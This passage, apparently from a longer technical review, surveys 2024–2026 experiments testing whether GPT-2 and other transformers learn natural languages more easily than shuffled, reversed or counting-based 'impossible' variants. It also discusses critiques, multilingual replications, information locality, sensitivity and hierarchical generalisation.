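In the third experiment, the researchers looked inside the networks for the mechanism that chooses between the singular and plural markers. They ran a model on pairs of inputs such as "The boy clean his very messy bookshelf" and the same words with "boys". The hop languages strip the ending from the verb, so only the subject shows which marker should follow. The researchers then copied the model's internal state at one layer and one token position from the plural run into the singular run, and checked whether the plural marker became more probable than the singular one. If it did, the copied state carried the information about number. They repeated this at every layer and position to map where that information travels.

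The map looked much the same for all three hop languages. Up to about the third of GPT-2's twelve layers, the information was at the subject. In later layers it was at the last token before the marker, which is the verb in the hop control and the last token of the fourth word after the verb in word hop. In the control, copying the right state changed the prediction in nearly 100% of cases by about step 1,500, halfway through training. The models trained on the two counting languages took longer to reach that rate.

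Kallini and colleagues describe this as a natural solution to an unnatural pattern. But exchanging "boy" for "boys" changes only which marker is correct, not its position, so the map does not show how the model keeps track of when four words have passed. According to linguists, this counting is what makes the rule impossible.

The researchers also tested whether the unnatural rules had impaired the models' ability to represent phrases in general. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal states whether a string such as "strawberry ice cream" was a noun phrase, a verb phrase or one of three other kinds. For the hop family, they used sentences that the rules leave unchanged, and for the other family, both ordinary and reversed sentences. The classifiers did about equally well on every model, so learning to count words had not stopped GPT-2 from representing phrases.

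GPT-2's positional encodings might explain all these results. Attention does not by itself register the order of tokens, so GPT-2 adds to each token a set of numbers that encodes its position in the text. These encodings might make counting easier, or make some word orders easier than others. The team therefore repeated the experiments without them. A model without positional encodings can still infer the order to some extent, because at each position it has access only to the tokens before it. The main findings held up. The one notable change was in the test on phrases, where the models trained on partial reverse did significantly worse than the others for the first 2,000 steps and then recovered.

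### Hunter's objection

Word hop comes closest to the linguists' examples, and it was harder for GPT-2 to learn than its control. Kallini and colleagues took this as evidence that the model is biased against rules based on counting. Tim Hunter, a linguist at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed in a 2025 article in the journal *Computational Linguistics* that the result is evidence of something else.

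Linguists have claimed that counting rules are harder than phrase-based rules for linking distant words, not that they are harder than no rule at all. To test this, an experimenter needs to compare a marker separated from its verb by a fixed number of words with one separated from its verb by a phrase. The hop control instead puts the marker right beside the verb, as in "He clean ◆ his very messy bookshelf", while word hop puts it four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf ◆". The two languages share all the English rules that do depend on phrases, such as which noun the verb agrees with and which auxiliary moves to the front of a question. GPT-2's difficulty with word hop could therefore come entirely from the distance between the verb and its marker.

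Hunter proposes a fairer opponent for word hop, a language whose marker stands at the end of the phrase that follows the verb, usually its object. For the messy bookshelf, the two languages produce the very same sentence, because "his very messy bookshelf" happens to be both the object and four words long. Like the question about the chuckling zebra, it cannot tell a linear rule from a hierarchical one. Other sentences can:

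| Word hop | Hunter's phrase-based language |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee ◆ | He clean the bookshelf ◆ with glee |
| He clean it with a big ◆ red broom | He clean it ◆ with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is ◆ messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy ◆ |

A human-like learner should find the right-hand column easier, even though the distance between verb and marker varies from one word to five in these examples. Hunter suspects that networks will have more trouble with that column than with word hop, according to Quanta Magazine. If he is right, GPT-2's preference would be the opposite of the human one on the point that matters most to the linguists.

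His second proposal keeps the control and changes the counting language. English has a slot before the verb for an auxiliary such as "will", and the verb's ending is grammatically tied to that slot. In the control, this tie follows phrase structure. The new language would instead put the marker four words after the slot, giving "He clean his very messy ◆ bookshelf". Adding "always" before "clean" would then move the marker to after "very".

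Both comparisons are hard to carry out. The first requires software that finds the end of the right phrase in millions of sentences, and linguists disagree about how to analyze some of them. In the second, the control's marker always follows a verb, while the counting rule can put it after a noun, an article or anything else. That alone might make the control easier to learn. Hunter points out that the original comparison between word hop and its control has the same flaw, so the result has another possible explanation besides distance.

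He grants that people may learn a counting rule in a simple enough experiment, and that a model could share the human bias and still learn such rules to some degree. He does not predict in the paper what a fair test would find, and says only that this test does not bear on the issue. His objection does not apply to the shuffled and reversed languages, though these are further from anything linguists have debated.

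Nobody on the other side has disputed the point. In December 2025, Kallini and Potts cited Hunter on the importance of phrases, described his pairs as new candidates for testing, and asked what class of language models could capture the asymmetry. Quanta Magazine had reported in January 2025 that the team planned to include his comparison in a follow-up study.

### A preference of degree

Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well is, taken literally, false for GPT-2 small. The model learned English faster and better than shuffled English, even when the shuffled text was no harder for a perfect predictor to predict. But the difference was slight for fully reversed English and the hop languages. Because the model came within a few percent of its English score on reversed English, it has no universal grammar in the strict sense.

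The models also all shared one design, and the languages were all variants of English, limits that Kallini and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have since tried other languages. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), for example, extends the token-hop test to Italian and Russian. On their own, the 2024 experiments established that a small transformer has a graded preference for English over certain variants of it, but not that the preference has anything to do with phrases.

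## 2025: tests across many languages give conflicting results

GPT-2's preference in the 2024 experiments might have been specific to English. In 2025, three groups extended the tests to other languages. One found that GPT-2 learns almost every real language better than altered versions of it. Another found no such tendency. The third, which tested implausible languages instead of impossible ones, found a mild preference for common word orders. All three started from random weights, so they measured architectural bias.

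### Twelve languages with the same content

In *Anything Goes?*, Xiulin Yang and three co-authors tested twelve languages from four families: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian and Turkish. They collected about a million sentences available in all twelve languages, two thirds of them from film subtitles. The English part has about 10 million words. As a check, they repeated the original experiment on a tenth of its English text and got the same ranking of the shuffled languages.

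For each language, the team made nine altered versions: a full reversal, an even-odd shuffle, three fixed shuffles, and local shuffles within groups of two, three, five and ten tokens. As before, a perfect predictor would do as well on all nine as on the real language. They trained GPT-2 small on each version with three random seeds.

That makes 108 comparisons between a real language and an altered version. In 107 of them, the real language had the lower average perplexity throughout training. The exception was Italian, which had slightly higher perplexity than its version with neighboring tokens swapped, though the difference was not statistically significant. But the gap between real and altered languages often shrank as training went on. By the last measurement, it was significant in only 66 of the 108 comparisons, and these were spread very unevenly.

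| Language | Altered versions significantly harder at the end, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Dutch, Russian, Turkish | 9 |
| Polish | 8 |
| Chinese, German, Romanian | 7 |
| Arabic | 5 |
| English | 4 |
| Portuguese | 1 |
| French, Italian | 0 |

With three training runs per version, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the zeros for French and Italian don't prove that GPT-2 learned those altered versions equally well. They still show that the preference is less robust in some languages than in others. English, the language of the original experiment, is not among the clearest cases.

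Yang and colleagues also ran a stricter test that pooled all the languages. If GPT-2 separated possible languages from impossible ones, every real language would have a lower perplexity than every altered one, but Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three. A classifier that used only perplexity to tell real languages from altered ones scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The texts had the same content in every language, but the tokenizers differed, so the perplexities are not fully comparable across languages.

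### Nine languages from Wikipedia

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) applied the method of the 2024 experiments to more languages and got a very different result. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of nine languages (Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian) and on six altered versions of each text. Four of the alterations were familiar: a fixed shuffle, a swap of neighboring words, partial reversal and full reversal. The other two were a "switch", which exchanges the first and third words of every sentence, and a "hop", which puts a marker three words after each verb. Where an alteration needed a marker, the control text had one too.

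For each of the 54 pairs, they averaged the gap between the two perplexity curves over all of training. The real language was easier in 28 pairs, about as many as chance would give. The swap of neighboring words came closest to the expected pattern, with the real version easier in eight of the nine languages. With the switch, GPT-2 did better on the altered version in seven of the nine.

Ziv and colleagues then asked whether GPT-2 separates real languages from impossible ones as groups. They thought it unfair to require every real language to be easier than every impossible one, because history and the needs of communication also affect which languages exist. Their weaker criterion compares two variances in perplexity. The across-language variance is the variance among languages that have undergone the same alteration, or none. The within-language variance is the variance among versions of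 the same language. They reasoned that if GPT-2 shared the human bias, real languages would have similar perplexities and each would differ widely from its own impossible versions, so the within-language variance would be larger.

Three of their languages are enough to show the calculation. The table gives the lowest perplexity each model reached, rounded to a whole number.

| | German | English | Russian | Variance across languages |
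|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 741 | 1,066 | 1,453 | 85,000 |
| Fixed shuffle | 739 | 1,068 | 1,467 | 89,000 |
| Neighbors swapped | 749 | 1,104 | 1,531 | 102,000 |
| Variance within the language | 19 | 305 | 1,153 | |

The German values differ from their mean of 743 by 2, 4 and 6, so their variance is (4 + 16 + 36) / 3, or about 19. The values for the unaltered languages differ from their mean of 1,087 by 346, 21 and 366, so their variance is about 85,000. Even the smallest variance across languages is more than 70 times the largest variance within one, so GPT-2 fails the criterion on these values. Ziv and colleagues got the same result with all nine languages, and also when they used the area under the whole perplexity curve.

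They call this condition lenient, but it is very hard to meet. Suppose GPT-2 had done 50% worse on both altered versions of all three languages, a clear preference for the originals. The average variance within a language would be about 70,000 and the average across languages about 155,000, so GPT-2 would still fail. This is because Russian starts out with nearly twice the perplexity of German, and that difference outweighs the effect of the alterations.

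The main evidence against a preference is how little perplexity differs between versions of the same language, and the comparison of variances adds little to it. Swapping neighbors raised perplexity by 1.1% in German, 3.5% in English and 5.4% in Russian, and the fixed shuffle changed it by less than 1% in all three.

### Word orders that languages avoid

Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, tested languages that are merely implausible. Languages that put the verb before the object, as English does, tend to put prepositions before nouns and auxiliaries before verbs. Languages that put the object first, as Japanese does, tend to do the opposite. Linguists call a language harmonic if it follows these tendencies. The researchers altered English to break one of five such tendencies at a time, for instance by changing "she can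 swim" to "she swim can". They made the mirror-image changes to Japanese. If networks preferred auxiliaries before verbs whatever the rest of the grammar, moving the auxiliary would make English harder to learn and Japanese easier.

They trained two kinds of transformer, GPT-2 small and LTG-BERT, on about 100 million words of Wikipedia per language, with three seeds each. LTG-BERT learns by filling in hidden words. How strong the preference looked depended heavily on the measure.

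| Measure | Altered languages with significantly worse results, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity at the end of training | 1 |
| Perplexity over all of training | 5 (all of them English) |
| Choosing the correct order from two versions of a sentence | 10 |
| Choosing the grammatical sentence in tests of other rules | 6 |

The extreme results in this table are partly due to the statistical tests used. The test at the end of training compared only six pairs of runs. With six pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, so the test finds a significant difference only if all six pairs differ in the same direction. The other tests treated results from twelve points in each run as independent. Successive measurements of the same network are not, so those tests overstate how certain the differences are.

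Errors in the altered texts are a more serious problem. The software that found the phrases to swap made mistakes. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 96% of the English auxiliary swaps were correct, but only 59% of the swaps involving "to be" and its complement were, though many of those errors were minor. A model trained on inconsistent swaps learns the new order less firmly. That would hurt most when the model has to choose between the two orders, the measure on which all ten altered languages did worse. Xu and colleagues concede that noise might explain some or even all of their findings.

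For harmonic orders, unlike impossible languages, there are human results to compare with the networks'. Xu and colleagues cite experiments with small artificial languages in which both adults and children favored harmonic orders, including adults whose own language is not harmonic. If the networks' preference is real, networks and people find some of the same languages easier. Transformers also work well on images and proteins, so their biases are presumably not specific to language. Xu and colleagues infer that people may not need a language-specific bias to prefer harmonic orders either, though this doesn't show that people's preference comes from a general bias.

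Yang and colleagues ran a related experiment on noun phrases, and it shows how perplexity can be misleading. A determiner, a number, an adjective and a noun can appear in 24 orders, some of which linguists have never found in any language. The team rearranged noun phrases in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese into five of these orders, including two that are unattested. One of those two turns "the three fantastically interesting books" into "books three the fantastically interesting".

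All five rearranged versions had lower perplexity than the natural language, though the difference was significant only in English. Even the version with the usual English order had lower perplexity than natural English, probably because real speakers vary the order. English has phrases such as "a beautiful five days", so a version that always puts the number first is more predictable. Unlike shuffling, fixing the order discards information, so the resulting perplexity is weak evidence about the learner.

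The team therefore also measured how often each model gave a sentence a higher probability in its own training order than in the other order. Their score was the rate for the model trained on the natural language minus the rate for the model trained on the rearranged one. Hypothetical rates of 97% and 92%, for example, would give a score of 0.05 in favor of the natural language. The score was positive for both unattested orders in all four languages, which suggests a human-like preference. But in English and Chinese it was positive for all five orders, including the one these languages normally use, so the test doesn't single out the unattested orders in those two languages.

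### Why the results conflict

The conflict is between Yang and colleagues and Ziv and colleagues, since Xu and colleagues asked a different question. Both groups trained GPT-2 small and tested the fixed shuffle, and they had five languages in common: English, French, German, Italian and Russian. Yang and colleagues found the shuffled version harder than the real language in all five, and significantly harder at the end of training in English, German and Russian. Ziv and colleagues found that shuffling changed perplexity by no more than 1% in these five languages, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

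**The choice of perturbation** cannot be the main reason the results conflict, because the two groups disagree about the same perturbation. It does affect the totals, since a third of Ziv and colleagues' comparisons involve the switch or the hop, which Yang and colleagues did not test. The switch moves only two words per sentence, so even a learner with a strong bias might show little difference.

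**Controls for markers.** These controls matter for the hop, but they can't explain the disagreement about the fixed shuffle, which has no marker. English with a marker three words after each verb looks easier than plain English because its perplexity is about 25% lower (805 versus 1,066), but the control's perplexity is almost the same (809).

Ziv and colleagues used Wikipedia text and roughly nine times as many words as Yang and colleagues. But Xu and colleagues found a preference with Wikipedia text, and the original GPT-2 study found one with 100 million words, so neither the source nor the amount of text seems to explain the conflicting results.

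Ziv and colleagues evidently trained one model per text, with a single random seed, since they report about 81 hours of computing for 81 texts at roughly one hour per experiment. Their curves are also noisy. Between steps 1,300 and 1,500, the perplexity of switched Finnish rose from 575 to 629 and then fell to 527. Noise like this can easily change which of two nearly equal languages comes out ahead, so the count of 28 out of 54 is hard to interpret. But it would not hide a large effect, such as the 58% increase that Jia and colleagues found for English, in many languages at once.

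Yang and colleagues used tokenizers that split words into pieces, so their shuffles scatter parts of words across the sentence, whereas Ziv and colleagues used whole words. Putting words back together is an extra difficulty unrelated to syntax, and Kallini and colleagues had already warned that tokenization can affect how much a model favors natural languages.

If tokenization were the main cause, the preference should be strongest in languages whose words split into the most pieces. Russian and Turkish, with about 2.05 tokens per word, fit this prediction, as does Italian, with 1.40. But Dutch, with only 1.51, showed a significant difference on all nine versions, while Arabic, with 2.19, showed a significant difference on five. Tokenization may contribute, but it does not explain the pattern by itself.

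Both groups measured perplexity, but Ziv and colleagues' model of ordinary English ended at 1,066, while Jia and colleagues' ended at about 23. Part of the gap comes from the units. The first figure is per word and the second is per token, which may be only a piece of a word, and perplexity is higher per word. *Anything Goes?* gives 1.45 tokens per word for English, so a perplexity of 23 per token corresponds to 23^1.45, or about 94 per word. Ziv and colleagues' figure is still about eleven times higher.

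For comparison, Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives a perplexity of 962 on newspaper text for a model that uses only word frequencies, and 170 for one that also uses the preceding word. The texts and vocabularies differ, but a score above 1,000 suggests that Ziv and colleagues' models had learned little beyond word frequencies. Shuffling the words in a text doesn't change the perplexity of a model that uses only their frequencies.

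Short training is a likely cause. Ziv and colleagues report 3,000 batches of 512 examples, each with room for 1,024 tokens. If every example had been full, each model would have processed about 1.6 billion tokens, more than twice what one of their graphics processors could handle in an hour even at its theoretical top speed. The models probably saw far less text.

Weak training is therefore the best available explanation of the conflict. To test this, researchers could train the same models until their perplexity on ordinary text is normal, then compare the languages again. Until someone does, the finding of no preference deserves less weight than Yang and colleagues' finding of a modest one. Their results, however, leave open how much of that preference lasts once a model has had enough training.

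### What it would mean if models learned impossible languages

The researchers also disagree about what these results would prove. In an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Futrell and Mahowald cited several of the experiments as evidence that language models have inductive biases that suit human language. The article drew many commentaries, and Futrell and Mahowald answered them in April 2026.

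Bowers and Mitchell object to the later experiments on the same grounds as the 2024 ones. They argue that models still learn some impossible languages easily, and that the ones models find hard are merely complex or random. They conclude that the experiments falsify language models as theories of human learning. They add that models need many orders of magnitude more text than children do, as one would expect of a learner without the right bias.

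The results in *Anything Goes?* give them some support. At the end of training, reversed text was not significantly harder than real text in five of the twelve languages, including English. The gap may also shrink with size, since Jia and colleagues report that scaling up makes impossible languages learnable. But the local shuffles don't fit the description "complex or random" well, and the shuffle in groups of ten was still significantly harder than real text at the end of training in nine of the twelve languages.

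Bowers and Mitchell could reply that rearranging ten tokens is more complex than rearranging two, and that any sensible learner prefers simple patterns. This reply is good because a preference for simplicity is very different from universal grammar. Ziv and colleagues make a related point about implausible languages. General learning mechanisms or the needs of communication might explain why harmonic orders are common, so a network's preference for them is not evidence of the specifically linguistic bias that Chomsky's followers propose.

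Futrell and Mahowald accept that the biases may be general, but they deny that a model has to fail at impossible languages before linguists can learn from it. They point out that people might not pass such a test either, citing Musso's experiment with unreal Italian rules. In their view, the models' success shows that the biases needed to learn a language can be soft preferences from many sources, rather than the strict, language-specific limits that generative linguists had expected. They do not take this as an argument against innate biases, because those could also be soft.

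Another commentary, *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), calls it "self-serving and unscientific" to judge models by how well they fit a particular theory of language. The objection has some force here, because researchers also use theory to decide which realistic invented languages count as impossible. It is weaker against Bowers and Mitchell's point about the amount of text children need, which doesn't depend on any theory of grammar.

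Resnik, another commentator, doubts that models and people use the same mechanisms, and compares them to sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that if scientists who knew only dolphins could examine sharks' brains, they would learn which parts of the dolphin's method are necessary for catching prey and which are only one of several solutions. This is a sound defense of studying language models, but making it means giving up the claim that a model's learning must resemble a child's.

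Kallini and Potts turn this position into a research plan. Researchers would train models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, work out which biases explain the results, and state what each feature of the model corresponds to in people. They would then change the model's design to see whether it separates the two kinds of language better, and repeat the process. Cases where models and people disagree are as useful to this plan as cases where they agree.

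A research program that can accommodate any result can never be shown wrong. Kallini and Potts recognize that the hard part is stating informative links between models and people, and they give an example that could fail. Many current models have effectively perfect memory over long stretches of text, while people do not. If limited memory is part of what makes some languages impossible for people, then restricting a model's memory should make it worse at learning those languages than at learning real ones, compared with an unrestricted model. If the restriction hurt both kinds of language equally, that would count against the idea.

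## 2024 to 2026: what transformers find easy to learn, and why

GPT-2 learns most real languages somewhat faster than scrambled versions of them, but the experiments that established this don't show why. The cause might be grammar, or a much simpler property that grammatical text happens to have. Researchers have tested three candidates: related words stand close together, changing a single symbol rarely changes the right answer, and rules refer to phrases. They mostly trained small networks from random weights, so their results concern architectural bias.

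### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues suggested that shuffling makes English harder for GPT-2 because it pulls apart words that help predict each other. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned this suggestion into a measurement. Their m-local entropy is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a predictor that sees only the m − 1 symbols before it:

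H = Σ P(c) × [−Σ P(y | c) log P(y | c)]

Here c runs over all stretches of m − 1 symbols, and y runs over everything that can come next, including the end of the sentence. The bracketed term is the average surprisal after c, and P(c) is how often c occurs.

A toy language shows how a shuffle affects this number. Every sentence has two pairs of words, and each pair is independently "salt pepper" or "bread butter" with equal probability, so there are four equally likely sentences. The shuffle swaps the second and third words, so "salt pepper bread butter" becomes "salt bread pepper butter". The table shows the uncertainty for a predictor that sees only one preceding word (m = 2).

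| Preceding word | What follows in the original | Bits | What follows after the shuffle | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | pepper | 0 | any of the four words | 2 |
| bread | butter | 0 | any of the four words | 2 |
| pepper | the end (half the time), salt or bread | 1.5 | the end (half the time), pepper or butter | 1.5 |
| butter | the end (half the time), salt or bread | 1.5 | the end (half the time), pepper or butter | 1.5 |
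| Average | | 0.75 | | 1.75 |

The four words are equally common, so the 2-local entropy is the unweighted average of the rows. The shuffle more than doubles it. But the shuffle doesn't make prediction harder for a predictor that uses the whole sentence so far, because both versions have four equally likely sentences, or 2 bits of uncertainty per sentence.

Someya and colleagues made 123 altered versions of about 200,000 newspaper sentences, using only alterations that a perfect predictor could undo. They trained a small transformer and an LSTM on each version and on the original, with five seeds. They estimated the m-local entropy of each text from counts of short word sequences. With m = 4, the values were:

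| Version of the text | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.92 |
| Reversed | 2.98 |
| Shuffled in groups of three | 3.68 |
| Even-odd shuffle | 3.76 |
| Shuffled in groups of seven | 4.03 |
| Fixed shuffle of the whole sentence | 4.60 |

This nearly matches the order of difficulty found for GPT-2 in 2024, including the surprising ease of reversed English. Across all 124 texts, 4-local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in final loss for both networks. This measure also makes more precise Bowers and Mitchell's objection that the hard languages are merely complex. The complexity that matters here is local entropy, which makes no difference to a predictor that has perfect memory and knows the rule.

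Nearly all of these texts were shuffles of the same English sentences, so the correlation might reflect something else that shuffling changes. Someya and colleagues therefore generated 225 artificial languages from random finite-state machines, which move between a few states and emit a symbol with each move. Languages with higher m-local entropy were again harder for both networks. As they acknowledge, this is still a correlation, and such machines produce languages far simpler than those people speak.

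McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, went to the other extreme and built languages with no local information. In a k-antilocal language, the last k symbols give no information about the next one. For k = 2, imagine three people reading aloud from different books, taking turns after every word. The last two words always come from the other two books, so a listener has to go back three words to find a clue to the next one. In the control language, each reader finishes before the next begins, so the content is the same but the clues are close by.

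They trained GPT-2 small on such languages, with six symbols and k from 1 to 8. Every model ended within 1% of the lowest possible loss, however antilocal its language, but those trained on antilocal languages lagged behind their controls during the first 5,000 steps or so. The lag generally grew with k.

Someya's networks, by contrast, still did worse on less local text when training ended. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that ordinary text has many more short dependencies than long ones, so a network gets less training on the long ones, whereas all the dependencies in an antilocal language have the same length. Someya's networks may also simply not have finished learning. They trained on about 5 million words of newspaper English, while McInnerney's trained on about 80 million symbols of a very simple language. Under either explanation, there is much better evidence that locality affects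 how fast a transformer learns than that it limits what a transformer can learn.

The preference for locality may also show up in what models write. *Language Re-generation* took GPT-2 models that Kallini and colleagues had trained on altered English and fine-tuned them to restore the original sentences. Grammatically related words were closer together in the restored sentences than in the originals, but a model that simply wrote plainer sentences would produce the same result.

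People very probably share this bias. Sentences get harder to follow as related words move apart, and *Language Re-generation* cites a 2020 brain study in which people could still combine the words of a scrambled sentence as long as related words stayed close together. The usual explanation is that human memory fades, but that can't explain the bias in GPT-2, whose attention has direct access to every earlier word in the text it is processing.

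McInnerney and colleagues suspect that the cause is predicting text from left to right. They also trained DeBERTa, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the context on both sides, and it learned the antilocal languages as easily as the controls. DeBERTa differs from GPT-2 in other ways, such as how it encodes position, so this result is only suggestive. If the explanation is correct, people and GPT-2 would share part of the cause, since people also take in speech one word at a time.

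Transformers' biases match people's less closely for the sounds of language. Elsner and Black (2026), in *Sub-regular inductive biases in a phonological transformer*, found that transformers can have biases that agree with some patterns in the world's sound systems. But the transformers treated rules differently depending on whether a sound affects later or earlier sounds, in a way that is not typical of human learners.

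Locality also makes Hunter's criticism of the 2024 experiments more serious, because word hop would be harder to learn than its control for a network that has a bias toward locality but none toward grammar.

### Low sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function is the number of single-symbol changes that alter its output, averaged over all inputs. For strings of ten symbols, each a zero or a one, parity (whether the number of ones is even) has a sensitivity of 10, because changing any symbol reverses the answer. Copying the first symbol has a sensitivity of 1. Majority (whether there are more ones than zeros) has a sensitivity of about 2.5, because a single change can alter the answer only when the numbers of ones and zeros are close.

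Recurrent networks learn parity easily, but transformers have great trouble with it, and what they learn on short strings fails on longer ones. For a while theorists looked for the reason in limits on what transformers can compute, but in 2022 Chiang and Cholak constructed by hand a transformer that computes parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) explains that even when a network is large enough for a task, a rugged loss landscape may keep training from finding the solution.

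Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that the landscape around sensitive functions has this problem. Attention takes a weighted average of the input. If the input has 100 symbols and attention is spread evenly, changing one symbol shifts the average by around 1%, yet for parity that shift has to reverse the answer. The network can magnify the shift with very large weights or with layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values and so enlarges small differences between nearly equal ones. For parity, the magnification has to increase as strings get longer.

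So much magnification requires very precise weights, and a slight change to them usually destroys it. Hahn and Rofin measured this fragility by the expected squared change in the output after a tiny random change to all the weights. For a network whose answers are +1 and −1, they showed that in the limit of long inputs

fragility ≥ S / n − a small correction

where n is the length of the input and S the average sensitivity. The correction shrinks as the network gets wider. For parity S / n is always 1, which is the squared error of a network that has lost the answer entirely and outputs 0. For copying the first symbol it is 1 / n, which goes to zero. A network that computes parity on long strings is therefore isolated, because almost all networks with nearly the same weights compute something else.

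The experiments agreed with the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols, and fragility rose steadily with length for parity but hardly at all for less sensitive functions. To test directly for a bias toward low sensitivity, they drew random functions on strings of ten symbols, showed a transformer the answers for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had it fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the original functions, especially when the transformer had seen few answers. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites another study that connects low sensitivity with flatter, more robust solutions for functions whose inputs are not limited to zeros and ones.

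The proof has three limits. It describes the loss landscape but not the path that training takes through it. It covers only very long inputs. It also applies to transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input, whereas each position in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

A transformer can avoid this difficulty by writing down intermediate steps. It can output the parity of the first symbol, then of the first two, and so on. Each step has low sensitivity because it depends only on the previous result and one new symbol. With this method, Hahn and Rofin found little fragility even at lengths around 300. Working in steps seems to help people in a similar way. Hardly anyone can tell at a glance whether 30 coins show an even number of heads, but anyone can work it out by going through them one at a time. The reasons presumably differ, since a person can't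 take in 30 coins at once, while a transformer can take in all the symbols but is unlikely to learn weights precise enough to combine them.

It is less clear how much this bias matters for language. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) tested a parity rule, which puts "NOT" at the beginning of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of sentences with an odd number. On 10,000 simple generated sentences, GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 1.63, about twice its loss of 0.83 on the unaltered sentences. But on the much larger BabyLM collection, the altered text had a slightly lower loss than ordinary English (2.73 against 2.81).

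Wang and Ma trained one model per condition and warn that their comparisons are only descriptive. The rule is also a poor test of sensitivity, since replacing one word with another doesn't change the word count. A model can put "NOT" in the right place without counting, because any sentence that didn't begin with it must end with it. Counting only helps the model predict where a sentence will stop.

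Their results for reversed English are another reason for caution. Reversal raised the loss on BabyLM from 2.81 to 3.54, which doubles the perplexity, whereas full reversal had made little difference in the larger experiments on GPT-2. Their LSTMs showed only small differences between conditions, in line with Mitchell and Bowers's 2020 result, but this comparison also rests on single runs.

Verb agreement has low sensitivity. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", changing "keys" to "key" changes the verb, but changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" does not. A rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun has equally low sensitivity and is more local. If a transformer prefers the hierarchical rule, something other than low sensitivity or locality must explain why.

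### Hierarchical rules

Early experiments suggested that transformers don't prefer hierarchical rules. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported a strong preference for linear rules when the data fit both linear and hierarchical ones, and *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) lists later studies in which transformers trained from scratch learned linear or counting rules.

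*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) traced many of these failures to the training objective. Earlier researchers had mostly trained networks to turn a statement into a question, using only errors in the question to adjust them. A network trained on language modeling also has to predict the words of the statement.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, including English questions, German questions and verb agreement. Only language modeling gave good results on every task. On English questions, transformers trained this way followed the hierarchical rule about 75% of the time on average. No other objective averaged more than 60% when the researchers varied the size of the networks. A GRU, one of the recurrent designs from the 2020 experiments, also followed the hierarchical rule when trained as a language model.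 The preference therefore comes less from the transformer's design than from training to predict every word.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that transformers generalize hierarchically because one set of phrase rules may describe whole sentences more simply than a separate linear rule for each dependency. To test this on the agreement task, they gave simpler grammars a higher prior probability and used Bayes' rule to calculate whether a hierarchical or linear grammar was more probable given the training sentences. Transformers generalized hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar was more probable, and failed to do so on a dataset where the linear grammar was. This supports their explanation, though a few datasets can't rule out others.

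A transformer can contain both the hierarchical rule and the linear one. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of test questions, and switched off some of its attention heads. With one set of heads off, it followed the hierarchical rule every time, and with a different set off, it never did. Both subnetworks remained for the rest of training, even as the full network followed the hierarchical rule more often. When the researchers trained on the original 100,000 examples plus 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork.

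The average of 75% hides large differences between runs. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained each model with 50 random seeds and varied the sentences that it had to copy rather than turn into questions. Some were center-embedded, with a clause interrupting the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". None of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule without such sentences, but the models strongly favored it when all the copied sentences were center-embedded.

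With a mixture, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some runs settled at either 100% or 0% on the test questions, while others kept swinging between the rules. Every run was perfect on questions like those in its training data. As with the recurrent networks of 2020, a single run is weak evidence of a design's bias.

The copied sentences are consistent with either rule, since none of them is turned into a question. But they make phrase structure more useful for predicting text, and this is enough to make the model favor the rule based on phrase structure.

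People plausibly prefer hierarchical rules too, and the simplicity explanation could also apply to them. If so, children need no special instinct for grammar, only a general preference for simple descriptions and a reason to predict or understand whole sentences. Yet children don't seem to divide into two groups as Qin's networks do, which linguists in Chomsky's tradition can take as evidence of a stronger, innate bias. Their critics can reply that 10,000 telling examples removed the variation in Ahuja's experiment without any change to the network. Which side is right depends again on how often children hear such sentences.

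### Learning a language and passing it on

Most of these experiments measure how fast or how well a network predicts text. That leaves a gap in the argument about impossible languages, because a community could keep speaking a language that takes its children a little longer to learn. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) tried to fill this gap by training GPT-2-style models on altered versions of English and testing two abilities that speakers need.

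The first test used BLiMP, a collection of nearly identical sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "The keys are missing" and "The keys is missing". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Scores fell only gradually as the languages became less natural, so models trained on impossible languages had evidently learned a good deal of grammar. The decline depended on how much information locality the alteration had removed.

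In the second test, the models had to produce sentences. Models trained on the impossible languages produced far fewer good long sentences.

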